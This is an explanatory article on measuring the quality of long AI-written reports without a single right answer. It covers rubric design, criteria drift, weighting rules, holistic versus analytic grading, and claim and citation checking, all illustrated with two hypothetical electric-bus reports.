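# How to measure the quality of long or many-sided AI outputs that have no single correct answer

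## Why long AI outputs are hard to score

AI systems now write research reports, business plans, literature reviews and whole computer programs. People need to judge this work to choose between systems, decide whether to act on a report, or train the next model. A short question with one right answer is easy to score because a marker can compare the response with an answer key. A *long-form output*, meaning one too long or too many-sided to mark simply right or wrong, usually has no key. Its quality can vary along several *dimensions*, such as accuracy, coverage and clarity.

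Research on long outputs has grown quickly. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) sorted more than 9,000 papers from the main computational-linguistics conferences. The share that studied long-form generation rose from just under a third in 2023 to half in 2025, under a broad definition that includes most free-form text but excludes translation and code. Tools for scoring long outputs have developed more slowly. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) looked at seven existing test sets for *model judges*, which are AI models that score or compare outputs. Average text length in those sets ranged from 94 to 446 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), compared with about 9,250 in the paper's own collection of reports, surveys, reviews and stories.

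Suppose a town council has to decide whether to buy electric buses, and it gets a 3,000-word report from each of two AI systems. Report A covers purchase price, running costs, the charging depot, the grid connection, winter range, driver training, air quality and grants. It contains nine factual errors, including a winter range that is a third too high. Report B covers only price, running costs, winter range and air quality, and it contains two minor errors. It omits the grid connection, which could cost the town a great deal. The council's finance officer and its transport manager might well disagree about which report is better, even if both read carefully.

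### What changes with length

There are many good ways to write a report on electric buses. One consultant might open with costs and another with air quality, and *GEIS* (2026) notes that several different outlines can be valid for a long article. The right content also depends on who is asking. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a report-writing exercise at TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems. The exercise had 50 problem statements, 11 of which came with two different descriptions of the person who wanted the report. Assessors had to keep that person in mind when deciding what was important enough to include.

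The older automatic scores don't work when good outputs vary this much. Exact-match scoring gives credit only to an output identical to the reference answer, so it would give zero to every good report but one. Word-overlap scores count the words and word sequences that an output shares with a reference written by a person. They fail because a wrong report can share many words with the reference, and a right one can share few. The two best known are BLEU, introduced for machine translation in 2002, and ROUGE, introduced for summaries in Lin's *ROUGE* (2004).

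Automatic scores can be badly wrong even for answers of about a paragraph. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, found that repeating the question many times could beat a real question-answering system on one version of ROUGE, as could copying the answer to a random other question. Their own system scored higher than the human-written answers, yet human judges preferred the human answers by 68% to 14% in one comparison and by 72% to 17% in another. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, compared 12 automatic metrics with experts' choices between pairs of answers. None reliably matched the experts' overall judgement, though a few showed promise on single dimensions such as coherence.

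A long text can also be good in one way and bad in another. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) lists factual support, coverage of the evidence, citations, the handling of contradictions, the expression of uncertainty and coherence as separate ways a report can succeed or fail, and concludes that a single reliable checker or fixed score rarely exists. Reports A and B differ mainly in whether their claims have support and whether relevant information is missing, two dimensions that *DRBench Pro* (2026) treats as complementary. Within 3,000 words the two conflict, because each extra topic takes space and research effort away from the others and adds chances of error. A system can also improve its accuracy figure by leaving out whatever is hard to source, which is one reason to keep a separate figure for coverage, as Lawrie and colleagues did.

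The experts whom Xu and colleagues hired faced the same conflict. One of them, comparing two answers about why people go bald, preferred the one with broader coverage, which included both hormonal and environmental causes, to the one that offered a single theory. Accuracy decided a comparison of two answers about blood clots, where an expert marked one down for a false statement about blood thinners. Xu and colleagues attributed disagreements to experts weighting these qualities differently, not to one of them being mistaken, and an overall preference doesn't show those weights.

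Length makes errors both more likely and harder to find. If each report contains 100 claims, and each claim independently has a 99% chance of being right, only about 37% of reports will be free of error. At 95% per claim, fewer than 1% will be. Requiring perfection would therefore fail most long reports without showing which of them were better.

A set of documents can also be poor despite a high average score. In *DealsFlow* (2026), two reviewers checked 240 cited claims in 20 AI reports for venture-capital investors and found that 84.2% of the claims were fully supported. Yet 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction. The reviewers also found nine material issues that the reports had omitted, and checking only the stated claims could not have revealed them.

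Finding errors in a long report takes expertise and time. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) note in *DeepFact* that one research report may contain hundreds of claims and that verifying a single claim can take hours. They gave PhD-level specialists AI reports on questions the specialists had proposed, and hid test items with known answers among the claims. The specialists got 60.8% of the test items right. Four in five of those items contained a planted error, so even if the specialists got every sound item wrong, they missed about a quarter of the planted errors, and they probably missed more. The number of checks is also a problem. At TREC, the organisers needed 25,032 judgements to check the citations in reports of just 2,000 characters, and they left the 10,000-character reports to an automatic scorer.

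Some qualities belong to the whole output rather than to any one sentence or section. Chen and colleagues name overall organisation, consistency between sections, and the balance of coverage and depth across subtopics. Suppose the opening summary of Report A recommends twelve buses, but the cost table several pages later gives the price of ten. Each passage would pass a check on its own, and the error appears only when the two are compared. Doubling the number of claims roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs, from 4,950 for 100 claims to 19,900 for 200.

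*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looked for contradictions in AI-written fiction. The researchers asked models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, then had another AI model pull out suspect passages and compare them in pairs. The number of contradictions rose roughly in line with length. The most consistent system, a 2025 model, averaged 0.09 contradictions per story of about 9,000 words, or about one for every eleven stories. A tired reader could easily miss a fault that rare, and the count leaves out any contradiction the checking model overlooked.

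### Measures, ground truth, reliability and validity

An *objective measure* is a score that competent people would all get by following the same procedure, such as the share of claims in Report A that the cited sources support. A *subjective measure* is a person's judgement given as a score, such as the transport manager's rating of Report B as four out of five for usefulness. Neither kind is inherently better. If the council wants to know whether its members can follow a report, for example, their own ratings are the natural evidence.

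Finding out whether a measure is objective in this sense requires having people repeat it, because the name of the dimension reveals very little. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (2026) classes comprehensiveness, instruction following and insight as "relatively objective", which many readers would dispute for insight. Fact-checking sounds objective, but how well reviewers agree on it varies. The two reviewers in *DealsFlow* agreed on 92.9% of claims before they discussed them, which is 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In *NewsBench* (2026), domain experts who verified claims in news reporting reached only 0.39 on a similar scale. Part of the gap is probably due to the task, because a reviewer with the cited source open has less to decide than an expert who must judge whether a claim is true.

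*Ground truth* is an independent standard for deciding whether a judgement is correct. The manufacturer's signed quotation could provide it for the price of a bus in Report A, but no such document can establish which report is better. An expert's opinion is not automatically a substitute, as the 60.8% result shows. Huang and colleagues could mark their specialists only because they had altered the test sentences themselves and knew what was wrong with them. The specialists did much better when their role was to rule on the evidence after AI checkers disputed the existing verdicts. In that role, their accuracy on the test items rose to 90.9% over four rounds.

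*Reliability* is the extent to which repeated measurements give the same result, whether they come from the same *rater* (anyone who scores or compares outputs) or a different one. If the finance officer scores Report A at 80 on Monday and 55 on Friday, the score has low reliability. Long reports are hard to judge reliably, even for qualified people. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts, most of them computer scientists, ranked AI-written research reports in sets of three. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes, and the experts' agreement with one another was 55%, even though ranking is easier than scoring. Hwang and colleagues chose relative judgements because there was no single correct answer to score against, and people find it easier to say which of two reports is better than to give each a mark.

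*Validity* is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the quality it is named after. A "thoroughness" score that rises when someone pads Report B with repeated paragraphs is not a valid measure of thoroughness. Reliability does not guarantee validity. Two people who count the words in Report B will agree perfectly, but their count is no evidence of whether the council should trust the report. Researchers usually check automatic scores by seeing whether they rank systems in the same order as people do. Hwang and colleagues question this check because the order can match even if a score labelled "relevance" or "coverage" measures something else. Many studies give readers little help in ruling this out. Only around half of the papers that Mei and colleagues examined explained their choice of dimensions for people to rate.

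### The question posed in 2024

A second difficulty is that the people scoring outputs need a sound sense of how good their own evaluations are. This requires metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. In *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, Tankelevitch, Kewenig and colleagues (2024) argued that generative AI shifts much of people's work from producing content to evaluating it, a change that earlier studies had documented in programming and manufacturing design. Evaluators then need both good calibration, which is the match between their overall confidence and how often they are right, and good resolution, which is how well their confidence separates their right judgements from their wrong ones.

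People normally adjust their confidence by making a judgement, finding out whether it was correct and revising their opinion of their own ability. Someone who proofreads a page with ten known errors and catches six learns how many they missed. This process requires an objective standard. Tankelevitch and colleagues give the number of errors a user correctly detects as an example of such a standard, and an AI-written email as a case that lacks one. The council has much the same problem. An officer who feels 90% sure that Report A is the better guide will see years later how one decision turned out, but fuel prices and the weather will also have affected the result, and the officer will never see how the other decision would have turned out.

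Some benefits of AI output are also diffuse. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite a study in which people writing with a language model found its suggestions helpful even when they did not use them. They ask how a person could tell whether the generated ideas had helped or only felt helpful.

Tankelevitch and colleagues posed a two-part research question. The first part is what objective measures of quality would be useful for "long and/or multidimensional outputs", and they called for more varied measures. The second is whether users' own quality ratings, though subjective, could help users adjust their confidence in their evaluations. One possibility they mention is measuring self-consistency, the agreement between a person's judgements of the same outputs at different times or by different methods. This is much weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with an answer key, since a person could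 overrate the same report every week and be perfectly consistent. They suggested the idea for future work and did not test it. The research available to them on self-confidence and reliance on AI covered systems that give advice or a decision. They found no comparable studies that measured and manipulated users' self-confidence with systems that write.

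## Deciding which qualities matter and how they trade off

Every measure of quality, objective or subjective, depends on a choice of which qualities count. That choice is easier to make, and to defend, if people first write down who will read the output, what the reader will use it for and what decision the score will inform. For the bus reports, the readers are councillors without engineering training, who will use a report to decide how to vote on the purchase. The score will help officers decide which report to give the councillors.

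We can choose the dimensions by asking which faults could lead those readers to a worse vote. Accuracy matters because an overstated winter range could strand buses in January. Coverage matters because omitting the grid connection could leave the council short of money, and clarity matters because councillors can't weigh a cost they don't understand. Originality hardly matters here, though it would matter a lot in a short story. A different use would change the priorities. An engineer who planned to check every figure and wanted only a list of issues to investigate would care more about coverage than accuracy.

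### From "a useful report" to a number

People can agree that a dimension matters but define it differently. For example, two officers could agree on coverage while one counts every topic and the other counts only topics that could change the vote. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people who evaluate generative AI should treat this problem the way social scientists treat contested ideas such as democracy or ideology. They adapt a framework by Adcock and Collier (2001) with four levels: a broad concept, a defined concept, an instrument and a score.

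The broad concept (the "background concept" in the paper) is everything people might mean by "a useful report". They might mean that the report saves time, gets the facts right, is easy to read or stands up to questions at a public meeting.

The defined concept (the "systematized concept") is an explicit definition that connects the idea to things someone can observe. The officers might call a report useful if a councillor who read nothing else could vote without being misled and without missing any cost or risk large enough to change the vote. They would then choose *indicators*, the observable quantities that stand for the concept, such as how many of the figures the vote depends on are wrong, how many topics from an agreed list of ten the report covers, and how many of five questions a councillor can answer after reading it. The definition also has to state how the indicators combine.

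The instrument is everything used to produce the numbers, including the raters, their instructions and the arithmetic. When designing it, the officers decide whether an engineer or a clerk checks the figures, and whether one sentence about the grid connection counts as covering it. The score is the result, such as 6 out of 10 for accuracy.

The levels help people find the source of a disagreement. Suppose the transport manager objects to a coverage score of 9 for Report A. If the agreed list of topics left out fire safety at the depot, the definition needs to change. If a rater gave credit for a passing mention, the instructions need to change instead. Councillors and drivers can debate the definition without knowing about scoring software, which Wallach and colleagues count as a main benefit of keeping the definition separate from the instrument.

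They say that machine-learning researchers often appear to go straight from the broad concept to the instrument. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models. Both gave only high-level definitions of a stereotype, so crowdworkers had to use their own ideas, for example about whether a factually true generalisation counts as one. They argue from cases like these and report no experiment comparing evaluations that follow the four levels with evaluations that don't. The case for writing a definition down is still strong, because without one nobody can tell whether two raters disagree about the report or about the meaning of the word.

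### Criteria change while people grade

A definition of quality written in advance usually has to change after the first batch of outputs. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners, who all had experience building products on language models, set up automatic checks on an AI system's output. The system had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each one in a sentence. In sessions of up to 40 minutes, participants chose criteria, marked outputs good or bad, and saw how well the automatic checks matched their marks.

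Shankar and colleagues found that people need criteria to grade outputs but find out what their criteria are by grading, a pattern they named *criteria drift*. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two participants began by requiring everything the system picked out to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of them were. One of the two also said they had twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks.

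The participants may have moved from "all" to "most" because they had learned what they needed, or because they had lowered the standard to suit what the system produced. The study can't separate these explanations. People can check each change in a standard against a written statement of who will read the output and what they will use it for. The officers might sensibly stop asking for route maps once they see that the reports are clear without them, but tolerating wrong range figures because every report contains some would still leave buses stranded.

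The study was small, and the outputs were a few sentences long. Shankar and colleagues suspect that the criteria would have kept changing with more time, because people changed them in response to the particular outputs they saw, but nobody graded for long enough to test this. A 3,000-word report gives a grader more to notice, so the criteria may well drift more there.

Later tools are built to help people handle drift, on the assumption that it is normal. For *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), Chopra, Shankar and colleagues watched 12 practitioners refine AI scores for material such as essays and CVs. These practitioners also discovered their criteria gradually, and one asked whether the criteria were "ever going to be exhaustive". The researchers then built Attune, in which an AI model compares items in pairs and drafts criteria from the differences for the user to edit. Eight domain experts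 tried it, including a surgeon scoring casualties, who added age as a criterion because losing blood is more dangerous for a child. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also drew criteria from comparisons between outputs, and many of the added criteria concerned evidence and real-world feasibility.

Comparing outputs can reveal only the ways in which they differ. If every report left out the grid connection, comparing pairs of reports would not expose the omission. Some of Attune's users added a criterion of their own, saw that none of the items met it, and felt reassured that the tool's list was already complete. But the items would also all fail the criterion if they shared a serious omission. This is a good reason to base the list on the decision first and then use the outputs to correct it.

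Longer lists of criteria are not always better. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) built scoring criteria from experts' inline comments and refined them over several rounds. An AI model then compared the results with reference criteria in six fields. The refined lists mainly covered more of the reference criteria, but in some fields refinement also added more criteria that were excessive or inappropriate. The overall match improved in four of the six fields.

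*iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of people writing criteria and then using them. Its tool, also called iRULER, lets a user write a *rubric* (a written set of scoring criteria) and gives feedback on whether the criteria fit the task, the quality levels are distinct and the wording is descriptive. The user then applies the rubric to a piece of writing and can revise the rubric afterwards. Six people who went through the whole process made an average of 1.9 rounds of revision after their first attempt before they were satisfied. One noticed that a criterion called "organization" was also measuring grammar, and wanted to narrow it to structure. Another said that grading straight after writing the rubric "helps me spot flaws in my rubric right away", but found it overwhelming to judge the rubric and the essay at the same time.

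In a separate experiment, Bai and colleagues had 36 people write rubrics from scratch. Rubrics written with iRULER averaged 86 out of 100, compared with 80 when people saw scores on the same three criteria without explanations and 78 when they got only general comments. An AI model scored the rubrics on the criteria that iRULER had coached its users to meet, which favours iRULER. When a model scored them without those criteria, iRULER's lead was about six points. The study's two human experts checked essay scores but not rubric scores, so it is unclear whether the better-scoring rubrics would lead to better judgements.

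The officers can confine drift to a pilot. They would take a small, varied batch of reports, remove the names of the AI systems, and grade the reports with draft criteria. They would revise the criteria and grade again until a round produced no important changes, then freeze the criteria and grade everything from the beginning, including the pilot reports. Shankar and colleagues suggest this kind of regrading, and compare graders to teachers who adjust a marking scheme partway through a pile of scripts. Without regrading, graders hold the first report and the last to different standards. Freezing the criteria also prevents anyone from adjusting them to make a favourite system win.

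One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study thought people should look at 20 or more outputs before choosing criteria. Twenty tweets take minutes, but 20 reports of 3,000 words would take about four hours just to read. Five or six reports, chosen to be as different as possible, may be a reasonable compromise. A council with only two reports could practise on reports about earlier purchases. The criteria should stay frozen for only one comparison, because a new AI system may make new kinds of mistake. If the criteria then change, someone has to regrade the old outputs before comparing their scores with new ones.

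### Weighted sums, thresholds and profiles

Suppose the officers have fixed their three criteria and scored both reports out of 10 on each. They still need a rule for choosing between the reports based on those scores, and which report wins can depend on the rule.

| | Accuracy | Coverage | Clarity | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | At least 7 for accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
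| Report A | 6 | 9 | 6 | 6.9 | 7.5 | No |
| Report B | 9 | 5 | 7 | 7.4 | 6.6 | Yes |

A *weighted sum* multiplies each dimension's score by a weight that reflects its importance, then adds the results. With half the weight on accuracy, Report A gets 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.9 and loses to Report B's 7.4. Swapping the weights for accuracy and coverage makes Report A win by 7.5 to 6.6, although both reports' scores on each dimension stay the same. iRULER also uses a weighted sum, but with quality levels instead of marks out of 10. In one example, four criteria have weights of 25, 20, 30 and 25, and a draft at levels 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5 gets 56 out of 100.

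Weights set an exchange rate between qualities. If accuracy has a weight of 0.5 and coverage 0.3, five extra points of coverage make up for three lost points of accuracy, however low the accuracy already is. If people would refuse that trade, those weights are wrong for them, and perhaps any weighted sum is. People may not know their own weights, so it helps to find the weight at which the winner changes. If clarity stays at 0.2, Report B wins whenever accuracy has a weight above about 0.43. The officers then only need to decide whether accuracy's weight should be above or below 0.43, which is easier than defending an exact figure. Giving accuracy and coverage equal weights of 0.4 is still a choice, and it makes Report A win by 7.2 to 7.0.

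How much a quality affects the rankings also depends on how widely raters spread their scores for it. If they gave nearly every report 8 or 9 for accuracy but spread their coverage scores from 2 to 10, coverage would decide most rankings even though it had the smaller weight.

A *minimum threshold* rules out some trades. If a report needs at least 7 for accuracy, Report A fails, however good its coverage. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants wanted this distinction, saying that some criteria could fail while others "must absolutely pass". Thresholds suit faults that make an output unusable, but here a 6.9 fails and a 7.0 passes, even though a second rater might easily reverse the two scores. It is often more sensible to set a threshold on a specific fault than on an average. The officers could require that no figure the vote depends on is badly wrong, and that the report covers every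 cost above a set amount. Report A would fail because of its winter range and Report B because it omits the grid connection. It might then be best to send both back for correction.

A *profile* lists the scores separately, without a total. Report A's profile is 6, 9 and 6, and Report B's is 9, 5 and 7. Readers can see that Report A needs a fact-check and Report B needs more topics, and apply their own priorities. A profile produces a ranking only when one output is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. For example, a third report with 9, 9 and 7 would beat both others under any positive weights. Otherwise readers have to weigh the dimensions themselves, so a profile is little help to someone who has to rank 5,000 outputs.

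The best rule also depends on the field. A surgeon in Chopra and colleagues' study wanted rules with nested conditions, because altered consciousness matters more in an alcohol overdose than in trauma. A teaching assistant in the same study found such rules unnatural for essays and preferred to add and subtract points. Some purposes call for a combination of rules. The officers could reject reports with disqualifying faults, rank the rest by a weighted sum, and publish the profile so that councillors can see the scores that make up the total.

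### One overall judgement or separate scores

All of these rules assume someone has scored the dimensions separately. The alternative is to read the whole report and give one overall judgement. Educators were debating this choice long before AI writing, and they call the overall judgement *holistic* grading and the separate scoring *analytic* grading.

Sadler (2009) argues for overall judgement in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*. He says that even assessors who never made a mistake would grade many works differently by overall judgement than by a fixed list of criteria, because the list often misses what is special about a particular work. Report A, for example, might contain a shrewd warning that the bus maker is close to bankruptcy, which no one had thought to include in the criteria. Overall judgement can also take account of how qualities affect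 one another. Report A's wrong winter range also spoils its sections on running costs and timetables, so its broad coverage is worth less than the 9 that a weighted sum would count.

Sadler accepts that no independent method exists for validating a teacher's judgement of a complex work, which makes it hard to test whether overall grades are closer to the truth. He also sets aside works whose quality the criteria fully describe, such as a strategy for solving a class of technical problems, where correctness, efficiency and robustness may be all there is to value. Some software is like this, but criteria usually don't capture everything that matters in a report for councillors.

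People also seem to judge the work as a whole first, even when they are asked to use separate criteria. In *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) asked 12 lecturers at two universities to think aloud while grading two assignments. The lecturers judged holistically, and many did not use the written criteria at all. Those who did mostly used them afterwards to refine, check or justify a grade. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated chatbot answers on several criteria often confused one criterion with another, and tended to judge credibility by the number of sources an answer cited.

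Separate scores may therefore contain less separate information than they appear to. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) used 140 essays, nearly all by learners of English, that 80 trained raters had each scored overall and on ten aspects. Agreement between raters, again with 1 as perfect and 0 as chance, was 0.30 for the overall score and 0.17 to 0.28 for the aspects. Among the 12 most consistent raters, it was 0.58 for the overall score and 0.41 to 0.54 for the aspects. The overall score also correlated highly with the aspect scores. This correlation may be partly real, since good writers tend to be good at many things, and partly a *halo effect*, in which a general impression influences the judgement of each part. The raters gave the overall score first, which probably made a halo effect more likely.

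Raters can agree more closely on a total than on the separate scores that make it up, so greater agreement on a single number does not require a single overall judgement. In Bai and colleagues' study, two writing tutors scored the same 24 essays. Their agreement was between 0.80 and 0.87 on the four criteria and 0.96 on the total. Random errors in the separate scores partly cancel when the scores are added.

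The main argument for separate scores is that they show why one output did better and what to fix. Bannò and colleagues test this by comparing each aspect score with the same essay's average instead of with other essays, so a score is informative only if it identifies a relative strength or weakness. AI models tended to be better than a single human rater at finding relative weaknesses, while human raters were better at finding relative strengths. Applied to the bus reports, the test would check whether raters can tell that coverage is Report A's strong point, which is harder than giving good reports high marks throughout.

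One overall judgement is better when experts must choose among a few outputs, such as stories or strategic plans, whose qualities interact or whose merits are hard to list in advance. Separate scores are better when someone will revise the output, when readers have different priorities, when the person affected deserves an explanation, or when the criteria cover nearly everything that makes the output good.

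If time allows, it is worth collecting both an overall judgement and separate scores for each quality, ideally from different raters so that one person's general impression does not shape the scores. If the weighted total favours Report B during the pilot but an experienced transport planner prefers Report A, the officers should ask why. The planner may have noticed a quality missing from the list, which the officers can then add before they freeze the criteria. Or the planner may have been won over by confident prose and missed the error in the winter range.

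## Counting what can be checked: claims, citations, errors and use

Once the officers have settled their criteria, they can replace some judgements with counts of the claims that hold up when checked, the citations that lead to a supporting page, or the errors an expert marks. They can also measure the share of the work that somebody uses. Every such measure leaves out part of what makes a report good, and the result often depends on a choice that looks like a technical detail.

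### Splitting a text into claims

The most common method is to split a text into short claims, look each one up and report the share that is supported. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) established this approach. It checks *atomic facts*, short statements that each contain one piece of information, because sentences are often only partly right. In ChatGPT's output at the time, about 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Suppose Report A says in one sentence that a bus seats 70 people, costs £400,000 and runs for 200 miles in January, and only the range is wrong. Checking each atomic fact gives the sentence two out of three, while a strict check of whole sentences gives it zero.

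Min and colleagues asked three AI systems for short biographies of 183 people, and freelancers checked the facts against Wikipedia. They found support for 42% of the facts from InstructGPT, 58% from ChatGPT and 71% from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. Accuracy was lower for obscure people and towards the end of a biography. If long reports follow the same pattern, someone who checks only the opening pages will overestimate the accuracy of the whole report.

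The method assumes that every fact matters equally, that there is no room for debate about whether the reference source supports a fact, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies roughly fit these assumptions, but a report on electric buses doesn't. A wrong winter range would lower Report A's score no more than a wrong founding date for the bus maker, and two good studies might reach different conclusions about battery life.

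An unsupported claim is also not necessarily false. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that the freelancers had marked as unsupported. Wikipedia directly contradicted only 13 of them. For another seven, the relevant page didn't mention the claim. Five were matters of opinion, and the freelancers had marked three as unsupported by mistake.

Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which estimated a system's overall score with an error of less than 2%. That low error is weak evidence that its verdicts on single claims are accurate, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out in an average.

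In 2024 Wei and colleagues extended the method beyond biographies with SAFE. SAFE uses an AI model to split the text into claims, rewrites vague claims so that each makes sense alone, drops irrelevant ones and searches Google for evidence. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, objected that SAFE extracts claims nobody would want to check, such as "3.2 is a number". It also split a statement about a Napoleonic museum into four overlapping claims, so a single point counted four times. Their tool, VeriScore, extracts only claims that evidence could support or refute. When three raters compared the two tools' lists of claims, they preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements.

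Even when claims are extracted well, the evidence needed to check them may be missing. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with Google results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and were inconclusive for the other 42%. VeriScore counts inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a true claim that is hard to find online lowers the score as much as a false one.

### Rewarding detail as well as accuracy

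*Precision* is the share of claims that are supported, and a system can raise it by writing very little. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared five methods of training models to be more factual. The model with the highest precision on biographies wrote one short sentence per person, with an average of 0.4 supported claims.

SAFE and VeriScore therefore combine precision with *recall*, which here means how much supported material the text contains compared with a target number of claims, K. The combined score is F1 at K:

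- precision = supported claims ÷ all claims
- recall = supported claims ÷ K, capped at 1
- F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the officers check the sections on costs. Report A supports 34 of its 40 claims there, and Report B supports 19 of its 20. The last row of the table shows what would happen if Report B added ten true but irrelevant claims about the history of the bus.

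| | Supported claims | Precision | Recall, K = 30 | F1, K = 30 | F1, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 34 of 40 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Report B | 19 of 20 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Report B, padded | 29 of 30 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Report B has higher precision, but Report A scores higher on F1 when K is 30. If K is 21 or less, Report B scores higher on F1 too. K therefore has to reflect how much detail the council wants, and someone should set it before seeing the scores.

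Published scores depend on K just as strongly. *HalluLens* (2025) cites results from SAFE in which GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 out of 100 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, at 92.8, but scored only 73.5 with K at 64. SAFE based K on the lengths that people preferred. VeriScore uses the median number of claims across the responses being compared, so adding a wordy system can lower the other systems' scores. Amatya and colleagues found that changing the set of models moved F1 by more than 0.1 for identical responses.

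*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rejects K as a poor estimate of how many claims a full answer needs, and reports precision and the number of supported claims separately. This is probably better for the council too, because the officers can learn more from "34 of 40" and "19 of 20" than from 0.92 and 0.76, and can judge the trade-off themselves.

None of these figures measures coverage as the officers defined it. Padding Report B raises its F1 from 0.76 to 0.97, although it still omits the grid connection. A relevance filter can help with padding. When Amatya and colleagues removed irrelevant claims from the answers of models that wrote at length, precision fell by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general questions. But the AI model that did the filtering was right about only 55% of the claims it removed, so the true effect is probably smaller. The officers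 still need their agreed list of topics to detect an omission.

### How often the checkers are wrong

Claim checkers' error rates vary with the material. Two researchers on Amatya and colleagues' team labelled 300 claims, mainly to test VeriScore on biographies and general questions. VeriScore agreed with their consensus on 84% of the claims, while the two people had agreed with each other on 78% before discussion. Where both people agreed, VeriScore correctly judged 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If these rates held for the cost sections, Report A's true precision would be about 0.88 instead of 0.85 and Report B's about 0.94 instead of 0.95, narrowing the gap from ten points to six.

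Research reports are much harder to check. Huang and colleagues tested several checkers on 621 sentences from AI research reports, some with planted errors. VeriScore was right on 52.5% and SAFE on 55.9%. About 59% of the sentences were sound, so a checker that accepted every sentence would have been right more often than either. VeriScore accepted only 37% of the sound sentences. These tools compare a claim with short extracts from search results, but the evidence for a research claim is often spread across a whole paper.

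Huang and colleagues' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, uses the report as context, searches in several rounds and runs follow-up queries on each document it finds. It was right on 83.4% of sentences, and on 87.2% when it ran on the newer GPT-5. The test may favour it, because the experts revised the answer key after seeing DeepFact-Eval's arguments. But it also scored 82% and 85% on two older test sets with answer keys made by other teams.

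Other recent checkers also vary in accuracy. *ElementCheck* (2026) reached a balanced accuracy of 0.71 to 0.75, depending on the AI model it used, where guessing gives 0.5. In *Peerify* (2026), automatic labels matched a human consensus on 90.3% of 300 claims from peer reviews. Most mismatches were between full and partial support, and agreement rose to 97% when labels one step apart counted as a match. The AI checker in *NewsBench* tended to reject too much, as VeriScore did, and marked some claims that experts had accepted as unsupported.

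A rejected claim may therefore be correct and is worth checking again. An accepted claim is usually safer, but a person should still check the figures that the vote depends on.

Better checking also takes more time and money. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that VeriScore needs about 60 searches and model calls, taking 100 seconds, to check a 14-sentence response. At that rate, a 3,000-word report with 150 sentences would take about 18 minutes. DeepFact-Eval cost $1.16 per sentence, or about $175 for a report of that length. Checking ten related sentences together cut the cost to about $30, but accuracy fell to 76.3%.

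### Checking citations

Citation checking tests only whether a cited page supports the sentence that cites it. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used version for AI research reports, with 100 tasks in 22 fields. An AI model lists each statement with the web address it cites and merges statements that give the same fact from the same address. The model then reads each page and decides whether it supports the statement.

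This process produces two figures. *Citation accuracy* is the share of statement-and-source pairs that pass, averaged over tasks, with a report without citations scoring zero. *Effective citations* is the average number of passing pairs per task. If Report A had 50 pairs and 40 passed, its accuracy would be 80% and it would have 40 effective citations. If Report B had 20 pairs and 18 passed, its accuracy would be higher, at 90%, but it would have only 18 effective citations.

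Real systems show the same trade-off. In spring 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had 81% accuracy and 111 effective citations per report. Perplexity Deep Research had 90% accuracy and 31 effective citations, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search had 94% accuracy and about 10. In a sample of 100 pairs, the checking model agreed with people on 96% of the pairs that people judged supported and 92% of those they judged unsupported. Most claim checkers do much worse, though their task is harder.

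*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) points out that duplicate or low-quality sources raise the citation count while adding little information. If Report A cited five websites that all repeated the bus maker's press release, it could get five effective citations for one fact. Checking each citation alone can also miss support for a claim that needs several sources. The statement that electric buses cost less over twelve years might draw its purchase prices from one page and its running costs from another, so neither page would support it alone. The successor to DeepResearch Bench drops both figures and measures how many relevant facts the report found. This comes closer to measuring coverage, but someone has to decide which facts are relevant.

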